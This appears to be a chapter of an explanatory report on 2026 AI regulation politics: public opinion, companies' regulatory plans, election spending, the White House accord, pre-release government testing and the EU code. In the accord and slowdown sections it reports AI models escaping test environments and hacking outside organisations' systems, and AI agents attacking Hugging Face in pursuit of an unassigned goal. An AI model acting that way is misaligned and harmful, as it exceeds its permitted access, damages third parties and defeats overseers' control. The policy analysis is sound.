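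An experiment can separate the two causes better. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly selected state legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could do the same before a vote on an AI bill. Most legislators can probably guess that a majority wants regulation, so it would be more informative to tell them how many of their constituents would change their vote over the issue.

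### Reputation without a law

Public opinion can also influence companies directly, through their customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) gives several examples. Google fixed an AI search feature after people mocked its suggestion to put glue in pizza sauce, and OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising it after Vox reported on them. The researchers call this "soft" regulation because the only penalty is a loss of reputation.

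In the model, developers choose whether to make a safe product or a cheaper unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, avoid AI altogether, or follow one of two news sources. One investigates products, which makes it more expensive to follow, and its recommendations are usually right. The other is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

Take one set of numbers from the paper. A developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product and pays 0.1 extra to make it safe. If every user follows a source that is right 90% of the time, nine in ten adopt a safe product and one in ten adopts an unsafe one. The safe developer earns 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26 per user and the unsafe one earns 0.04, so safety pays. More generally, let *q* be the source's accuracy, *b* the developer's earnings per adopter, *c* the extra cost of safety and *x* the share of users who follow the source, while the rest adopt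 everything. Safety pays when

*x*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With these numbers, safety is worthwhile only if at least 31% of users follow the reliable source. If that source is right less than 62.5% of the time, safety isn't worthwhile even if every user follows it.

Users have to find the source worth paying for, too. Suppose a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one costs 0.8, and following the reliable source costs 0.05. The user's best choice then depends on how many products are safe:

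| Share of products that are safe | Best choice for a user |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Avoid AI |
| 30% to 88% | Follow the reliable source |
| Above 88% | Adopt everything |

Good reporting can therefore undermine itself. Once nearly all products are safe, users stop paying for news about them, and some developers go back to cutting corners. Reporting then becomes valuable again and the cycle repeats. A market that starts with mostly unsafe products can get stuck, because users avoid AI altogether, so developers gain no customers by investing in safety. When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried over a million starting combinations, 38.6% got stuck this way. Users and developers could escape in simulations where they occasionally tried something new. If reliable reporting is too expensive, users have no reason to follow it, and the middle row of the table disappears.

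The researchers assume that each user relies on a single source and that no source is biased. Both assumptions probably make reporting look more useful than it is. Real users may also be slower to leave than the researchers assume. Even among people who use AI daily, nearly three quarters think the government does too little to regulate it.

The model covers only harm to the product's user, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation. Users have much less reason to give up a chatbot because it might help someone else build a weapon, and a person who wants to build one might choose the chatbot because of that help. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own. Customers' choices do little to prevent harm by other users, however good the reporting is.

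## Why do companies and campaign groups seek or resist regulation?

Customers put little pressure on developers to prevent harm to other people, so the companies' own attitude to regulation matters more. In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers each published a plan for regulating their own products. The president of one of those companies was also among the largest donors to a campaign against state AI laws.

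### What a company gains or loses from a rule

The simplest reason for a company to want a law is that its rivals would have to obey it too. Suppose the precaution in the earlier three-company example costs 7 instead of 5, and one company pays for it anyway because its staff think it is right. The precaution still saves each company 3, so the careful company loses 4 while each rival gains 3. If a law makes all three take the precaution, each saves 9 and pays 7, ending up 2 ahead. The law leaves the careful company 6 better off and each rival 1 worse off. A company that already takes a precaution therefore has the most to gain from a law requiring it, and those that have been free riding may lobby against the law even though it helps the industry as a whole.

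Companies that sell across the United States would also rather follow one set of rules than fifty. A company that asks for "one national standard" may want a federal law that is stricter than the states' laws, or one that simply gets rid of them.

Companies may also prefer a written rule to unpredictable government decisions. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), officials improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer that has been through this might prefer a stricter law that it could plan for.

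Regulation can make customers more willing to trust a product they cannot inspect. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official who would like AI companies to measure success as airlines do, by how long they go without a crash. Regulation can also help a company in court, because a company that has met a legal standard can argue that it was careful enough. A statute could make compliance a complete defence, but that would remove much of the incentive that liability gives the company to do more than the minimum.

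Large companies may also support regulation out of self-interest, because rules can hurt smaller competitors more. If an audit costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for a company with revenue of $100 million. The larger company might welcome an audit requirement even if it didn't improve safety.

Other companies think the market already gives them enough reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use, said in September that "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every developer has the incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. This argument is more convincing for ordinary errors than for disasters that would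 cost more than the company is worth. Both men also have commercial reasons to resist a slowdown. Nvidia could sell fewer chips if developers trained models more slowly, and a shared limit on training speed tends to keep companies in their present order, which hurts any company trying to catch up.

### Three plans for regulation

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plans that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis published within five weeks of each other. All three want independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also want a single American-led body to set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

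Companies and campaign groups disagree about how much power to give the government. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a computing-power threshold would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or order its developer to withdraw it. The tests could be run by the government or by private organisations that it authorises and inspects.

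The body Hassabis proposes would resemble FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government supervision, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis expects industry funding to let it hire better engineers and pay for large-scale tests. However, a regulator that depends on industry money may find it hard to be strict.

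Companies' official policies can differ from what their leaders say. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five companies. Google calls for an industry-funded, government-supervised organisation much like the one Hassabis proposed, but developers would certify their own models before release, and the government would have no general power to block a release. OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing body, but does not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release.

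The table includes these official positions alongside the leaders' plans:

| Plan | Who would set standards | Who would test | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | A federal agency | The government or evaluators it authorises | The government |
| OpenAI | A national framework built around CAISI | CAISI and independent auditors | Not specified |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | An industry-funded body under government supervision | The same body | Nobody at first, later the same body |
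| Google | The same kind of body | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The developer |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new government regulator | Outside testers, as part of licensing | The regulator |
| Meta | Each company | Each company, while the government sees partly trained models | The developer |

Microsoft's plan is one of the strictest, since it would license both powerful models and the data centres that train them, but it dates from 2023. Meta rejects review before release and warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would then learn about a danger early but could do little about it.

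The choice of tester matters almost as much as the power to block. A company that hires its own auditor may look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic's more detailed framework would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder, and would ban financial ties between the two. Google would let established audit firms start by checking whether a company followed its own process, which is close to what California already requires.

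Elon Musk doubts that officials understand AI well enough to judge a release, so he suggests giving competitors a week or two to test each new model. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a reason to look hard for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, so somebody else would still have to judge the release.

### The call to slow down

Regulating releases does not limit how fast companies develop new models. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked the American government to prepare for such a limit. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures, calls for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

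The letter asks for the ability to slow down, without saying that anyone should do so yet. That probably made it easier to sign. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. This could matter where each company would slow down only if it expected the others to do the same.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down now: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

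He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models show many of the problems researchers need to study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay proposes three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent access to their offices and systems, much like an employee's.
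2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whether or not its rivals followed. An evaluator working inside a company could tell others whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, but would not slow the company down. For the third step, Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder to agree on. He also accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

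*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Altman by early afternoon and Hassabis that evening. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to a handful of companies. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown.

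The timing gave people reason to be suspicious, because the congressional elections were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Critics say leading developers want rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to the industry's advantage.

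The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported, for moral reasons, laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers liked these laws because they shut down legal competitors. A law can have both kinds of supporter, so finding that some supporters would profit from it is a reason to check who would bear the costs, but it does not prove that the law is bad.

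Most of the burden in these proposals would fall on the leading companies themselves. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly argues for fewer hurdles for small companies not working at the frontier. His plan covers only models above a threshold of computing power, and most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers. A company that reached the frontier later would also have to comply, but its other expenses would probably be much larger. For example, a $20 million audit would add 2% to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train.

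If regulation mainly helps established companies, it is also hard to explain why so much of their money goes to opponents of regulation. Donors to Leading the Future, the best-known network of groups opposing state AI rules, include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network itself argues that regulation entrenches established companies.

The charge that regulation protects the leading AI companies is more convincing when it concerns who writes the rules. A body that depends on the largest developers for money and expertise could approve the methods they already use and demand expensive changes from everyone else. A limit on the speed of AI development could also protect the leaders, because if every company has to slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Lighter duties for small companies do not solve either problem. A regulator with independent funding would help with the first,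 but any effective speed limit will preserve some existing advantages.

Sacks's test is useful but too strict. Anthropic accepted evaluators and OpenAI paused some of its training, though no law required either step. Neither company promised to hold back indefinitely while its rivals continued. But a company that sincerely wanted a common rule could also refuse to make that promise, because it would bear the full burden of holding back and get only part of the benefit.

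### What companies did about particular bills

Companies' records on specific bills often reveal more about their positions than their general statements do. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He says the company first wanted transparency laws because nobody knew which tests a stricter law should require, and that by 2026 the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

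That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it also suited Anthropic, which already published most of what the laws required. Anthropic had to change little to comply, while the laws made its competitors publish this information too. The stricter law it now proposes would be a better test of its sincerity, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

In 2024, the California bill SB 1047 tested whether AI companies would accept a legal duty to take precautions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI rather than the states. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Musk supported the bill. Nearly all of these companies had signed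 pledges to manage the dangers that the bill addressed, but the pledges did not make them willing to accept a legal duty.

OpenAI has since become friendlier to state laws. It now calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead towards a national standard. It wants each of these laws to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws unless it is at least as strict as the standards in Anthropic's own proposal. This condition distinguishes its position from that of a company that only wants to avoid state regulation.

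### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign groups on both sides spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise unlimited money if they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses official filings to count $72.3 million of spending by groups focused on AI. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry for other reasons spent $44.4 million. The count runs to 6 November, and the groups had until 3 December to file their post-election reports, so the final totals may be higher.

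Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm a16z, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. These gifts alone total $75 million, so the network may have plenty left for later campaigns, unless it spent heavily on things Gage didn't count.

Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the network aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support for state laws. However, the Brockmans gave their own money, and Stan was already calling the network OpenAI-backed in July, before the company set out its newer position in September.

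Groups that favour regulation have different aims. Some, such as Public First, concentrate on AI safety. Gage calls others "AI populists", including Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who would regulate data centres as well as AI. A law requiring developers to test their models would satisfy the safety groups, but might do little for voters who are angry about electricity bills.

The elections went badly for the industry's side. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, and so did its largest general-election bet, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five opposed by another populist group, Guardrails Alliance.

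These results do not prove that voters were choosing AI regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Democrats did well generally and that it is unclear how much AI mattered. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

Win rates can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can get an impressive record by backing likely winners, so six wins out of six are weak evidence of influence unless those races were close.

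Campaign money can influence legislators even when it doesn't change election results. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The same is probably true of a network that sets out to punish supporters of AI rules, so its losses in 2026 may make lawmakers less afraid to vote for such rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI groups were already changing tactics before election day because of a backlash from both parties.

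### Promises that head off a law

Companies can also influence regulation by taking just enough precautions that people stop demanding it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this strategy. Companies first choose how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying. If they do, both sides try to influence the law. Otherwise, the voluntary level stands.

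A simplified example shows how companies can avoid a law. Suppose a successful campaign would produce a law requiring 10 units of precaution, that each unit is worth 3 to the public, and that the campaign would cost the public 12. If companies already provide *x* units, the campaign is worthwhile only when

3(10 − *x*) > 12,

which means when *x* is below 6. Companies can therefore prevent the law by volunteering 6 units instead of the 10 it would require. If organising becomes easier and the campaign costs only 6, they have to volunteer 8. If it costs more than 30, they need not do anything.

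The public does not necessarily lose when voluntary action prevents a law. Six voluntary units are worth 18 to the public. The law would be worth 30, but the campaign for it would cost the public 12, leaving the same 18. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, voluntary action that prevents a law can leave both companies and consumers better off once lobbying costs are counted.

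The researchers tested part of the theory on toxic emissions in American states between 1988 and 1992. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the researchers treated higher membership as a sign that regulation was a greater threat. This fits the model, but group members may also have put pressure on companies directly. The data show that companies did more when they faced more pressure, but not whether their efforts prevented any laws.

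A federal law already required factories to report these emissions, so campaigners could see whether companies were cleaning up. Promises about AI are harder to check. If companies in the example promise 6 units but deliver 2, a public that believes them still does not campaign for a law, and the 2 units it gets are worth only 6. Pre-emption is much more harmful when the promise itself reassures people and nobody can see the precaution.

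### Promises that become law

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that these voluntary frameworks make effective regulation more likely. A published policy gives outsiders something specific to criticise and improve. He says he would have serious reservations about frameworks if he thought they made regulation harder, and he does not regard even very good ones as a full substitute for government action.

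Wildeford describes how a voluntary practice can become law in stages. One company tries it, several adopt it in a joint pledge, it becomes normal in the industry, and a legislature requires it of the companies that still refuse. Airlines' own associations, for example, developed technical standards that later became a basis for federal rules. Trying a practice first also helps legislators avoid requiring something that does not work.

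Voluntary practice can also create political support for a law, because every company that starts taking a precaution has a new reason to want it made compulsory. In the example with a precaution that costs 7, the company already paying for it gains 6 when a law makes its rivals pay too.

Wildeford also gives reasons why the process might fail for AI. Aviation had decades to turn its practices into law, while AI companies can train several generations of models before a legislature acts. Older industries could also learn from their disasters. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive to respond. Companies can also withdraw a promise before it becomes law. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed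 the promise in 2025.

### Which view fits AI?

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Christiano and Wildeford's view. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other companies promised their own in Seoul. California made them compulsory for large developers two years after Anthropic published its framework, and New York soon did the same.

But the same history can also support Maxwell and colleagues' theory. SB 53 required little that the leading developers did not already claim to do, and the stricter SB 1047 had failed the year before. The voluntary frameworks may have helped SB 53 pass while making a stronger law seem less necessary. Nobody can tell how large each effect was without knowing what California would have done if the frameworks had not existed.

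Congress had still not turned the White House commitments of 2023 into law more than three years later, so they seem less like a step towards regulation. But Congress has also failed to act on technology issues where companies promised much less, so the commitments may not have caused the delay.

The September 2026 accord came when the threat of regulation was unusually high, as the pre-emption theory would predict. If it was meant to calm Congress, it had not succeeded by December, when members had proposed three major bills. But none had passed, and the accord could still give hesitant members a reason to wait.

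The signatories' positions on regulation may be the best guide to the accord's purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for binding national rules before they signed, so they could plausibly treat it as a step towards a law. Nvidia signed about two weeks after Huang said no new laws were needed, which makes the accord look more like a substitute for one. A good test of which a signatory wants would be whether it supports a bill to make the accord's audits compulsory.

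## How do governments now enlist AI companies in managing risk?

Governments rely on AI companies for much of the work of managing AI risk. In the September 2026 accord, six companies promised the White House to set up internal checks and outside audits. American officials also test new models before release with the developers' help, and most leading developers have signed a European code of practice that helps them show they obey the EU AI Act. Companies can decline to join any of these arrangements, but declining some is much riskier than declining others.

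### The White House accord

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026), so that is the better title to use. "Super intelligence" here means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term, Mascellino reports.

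The document consists of about a page of text and a page of signatures. It describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they should not enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
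3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent accidents explain some of this. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee allows such warnings to bypass the executives, but this helps only if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

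Several layers of review catch more problems than one only if they don't all miss the same problems. Suppose the internal team and the auditor each miss one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one problem in 25 gets past both. But if the auditor only reviews documents that the internal team prepared, it will miss most of the same problems, and the two together will still miss close to one in five.

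The companies largely set the standard themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so a common standard may emerge later. Each company's audit reports go to its own board. Under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", companies should fix any faults an audit finds, but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce this.

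Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. His point about the race fits Gan's finding that the accord leaves companies as eager to be first as before.

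Much of the disagreement between Londono and Wheeler is about how much freedom companies should have. Freedom to choose controls is useful because the best methods keep changing. Letting a company decide whether it has failed is much harder to defend, since it would be judging its own case. The accord's outside auditor helps with this only if someone other than the company decides what the auditor must examine.

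Breaking the accord could still get a company into legal trouble. As BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out, the Federal Trade Commission already punishes deceptive claims about AI, and has acted against DoNotPay and Air AI. A signatory that advertised an independent audit it never had could face a similar case. When Trump listed the agencies that would go after misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, though that may mean little because he was talking about criminals, not companies' promises. State attorneys general can also sue over misleading assurances, as California has done.

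### What has happened since the signing

According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord raises the possibility that lawmakers will eventually make its steps compulsory. The companies committed to the four steps whether or not that happens.

The people who signed or promoted the accord disagree about how much it settles. Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg each called it a start, and Amodei said the means of addressing the risks were "still under discussion". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the matter as closed. Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that agreement on a law was hard to reach.

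Trump also said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By early December there was little public sign of an overseer, a committee or a completed audit. OpenAI announced in November that a central system could now halt its models quickly, which is the kind of control set out in the first layer. But the company had begun tightening its controls in August, after its own accident, so the accord probably contributed little to the change.

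### Government tests before release

The American government began pre-release testing of models well before the accord. Its testing body, CAISI, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that officials get access to models before the public does, can test them in classified settings, and receive versions with weaker safeguards.

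Those weaker versions let officials test what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still be capable of helping, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal or steal the model and remove its safeguards. A test of the public version would measure only how well the refusals work at the time of the test.

In early June, Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access for security testing up to 30 days before release. It also directed agencies to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and created a clearinghouse for information about AI and cybersecurity. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. According to BBB National Programs, it also offers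 no safe harbour, so companies that cooperate get no legal protection in return.

Two commentators in the online journal Just Security criticised the order for nearly opposite reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it provided the basis for a workable system but should have made the tests mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, thought it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid the usual rulemaking process and the accountability that comes with it. A statute that required the tests and set the criteria for passing them could answer both objections. Heath's concern soon became the more pressing one.

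### From a voluntary test to a licence

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government was worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July.

Export controls let the government forbid a company to supply sensitive technology to foreigners without permission. Congress did not design them to judge whether a chatbot is safe, but they can in practice restrict all sales of a model, because a company that sells it over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

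OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. No law requires a developer to get approval, but a developer that has watched the government remove a rival's best products has good reason to get it.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model earns $10 million a day, and giving officials access before launch delays it by five days, which costs the company $50 million. A 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's would cost $190 million in lost sales, and more if customers left for good. Giving early access is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a withdrawal by more than 50/190, or about 26 percentage points. If the delay were only one day, about 5 points would be enough. Companies therefore have reason to treat the test as compulsory even if the government doesn't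 use its power often.

This system can stop a dangerous model faster than any current US law. The Commerce Department took two models off the market within days of the order. SB 53 lets California fine a developer after it breaks its own framework. A regulator that had to go through ordinary rulemaking first might not have finished writing its rules by then.

Companies, however, found the change hard to plan for. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but by late June some people in it were longing for regulation like Joe Biden's. They may have wanted only to know what the rules were, not to have stricter safety rules.

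### A rulebook the public cannot read

On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft of the testing framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller ones. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with selected companies that might take part. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

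Conner lists some of the questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the arrangement. Unlike larger competitors that have seen a draft, a start-up that has not seen the rules cannot tell whether they cover its next model, or design the model to pass.

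There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the test questions would let developers train a model to pass them, and details of a cyberattack test might help attackers. Just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing next year's paper, the government could withhold these details and still disclose which models it tests, what kinds of danger it tests for, how long testing may take and who makes the final decision.

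Secrecy also weakens the incentive to make models safer. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on better safeguards. If it knows the safeguards would cut the chance of a 19-day withdrawal from 50% to 10%, saving it $76 million on average, it has reason to pay for them. If it doesn't know what officials are looking for and puts the chance at 30% either way, it expects the safeguards to save it nothing and might do better to spend the money on lobbyists.

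The public also cannot check whether the government treats companies equally. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration before June. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) notes that the company had refused, under pressure, to remove protections on its technology. The government may well have withdrawn the two models for sound security reasons. But without published criteria, outsiders, courts and Congress would all have trouble telling whether the same models would have stayed on sale if a friendlier company had built them.

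BBB National Programs distinguishes review from accountability. In a review, the government and a company exchange information and learn about a risk. Accountability requires more, including known standards, independent evaluation and some way to compare what a company did with what it promised. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in recommending them for AI, but the distinction is sound regardless. Officials may learn a great deal about new models from the American tests while everyone else gets almost no means of judging either the developers or the officials.

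### Europe's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that refuse to sign it must still obey the AI Act, whose duties the code spells out. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

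The safety chapter turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office, and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For each new model, it sends the office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. With some exceptions, it also uses independent outside evaluators, which the Act does not require.

*The Week in AI Governance*, written as the code opened for signature, lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere among the companies that agreed to sign. Microsoft signed too. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest, especially the copyright rules, overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

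Signing the code changes how a company proves that it complies with the law. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission can focus on whether the company follows it. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. By not signing, Meta avoided the code's procedures, but it must still follow the law and may have made its legal position less certain.

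*The Week in AI Governance* calls the signatures a considerable strengthening of companies' commitments and expects that even Anthropic will have to do more in places. This seems right, mainly because a company cannot rewrite the code by itself. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it was changing its own policy. A signatory that wants to drop part of the code has to withdraw from the code or persuade the Commission that its alternative is good enough.

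The fines are also large enough to influence companies' decisions. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or $600 million. If it could save $50 million by skipping an evaluation, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying it was above 8.3%. It is still unclear how strict the Commission will be, since it has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026.

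The code also has weaknesses. Developers still do most of the risk assessment themselves and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a regulator without enough skilled staff might accept poor arguments. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies can publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports instead of the full documents. But anyone can read the code and see what a signatory has agreed to do, while only a small group can do this with the American framework.

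### Britain's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models, but no law requires companies to cooperate. Developers first promised the institute access at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several were slow to provide it. The institute has since tested at least one of the most capable models before its release. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results from a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had not yet released.

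Companies gain expert testing and some credibility. The institute gains knowledge it can share with ministers and, as in that report, with the public. But it cannot block a release, and a company that dislikes its findings can stop providing access. Access may also depend on US policy. Conner asks whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

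In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that accepted another British pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises conferences, drafted them. A company that breaks a principle risks embarrassment but probably few other consequences.

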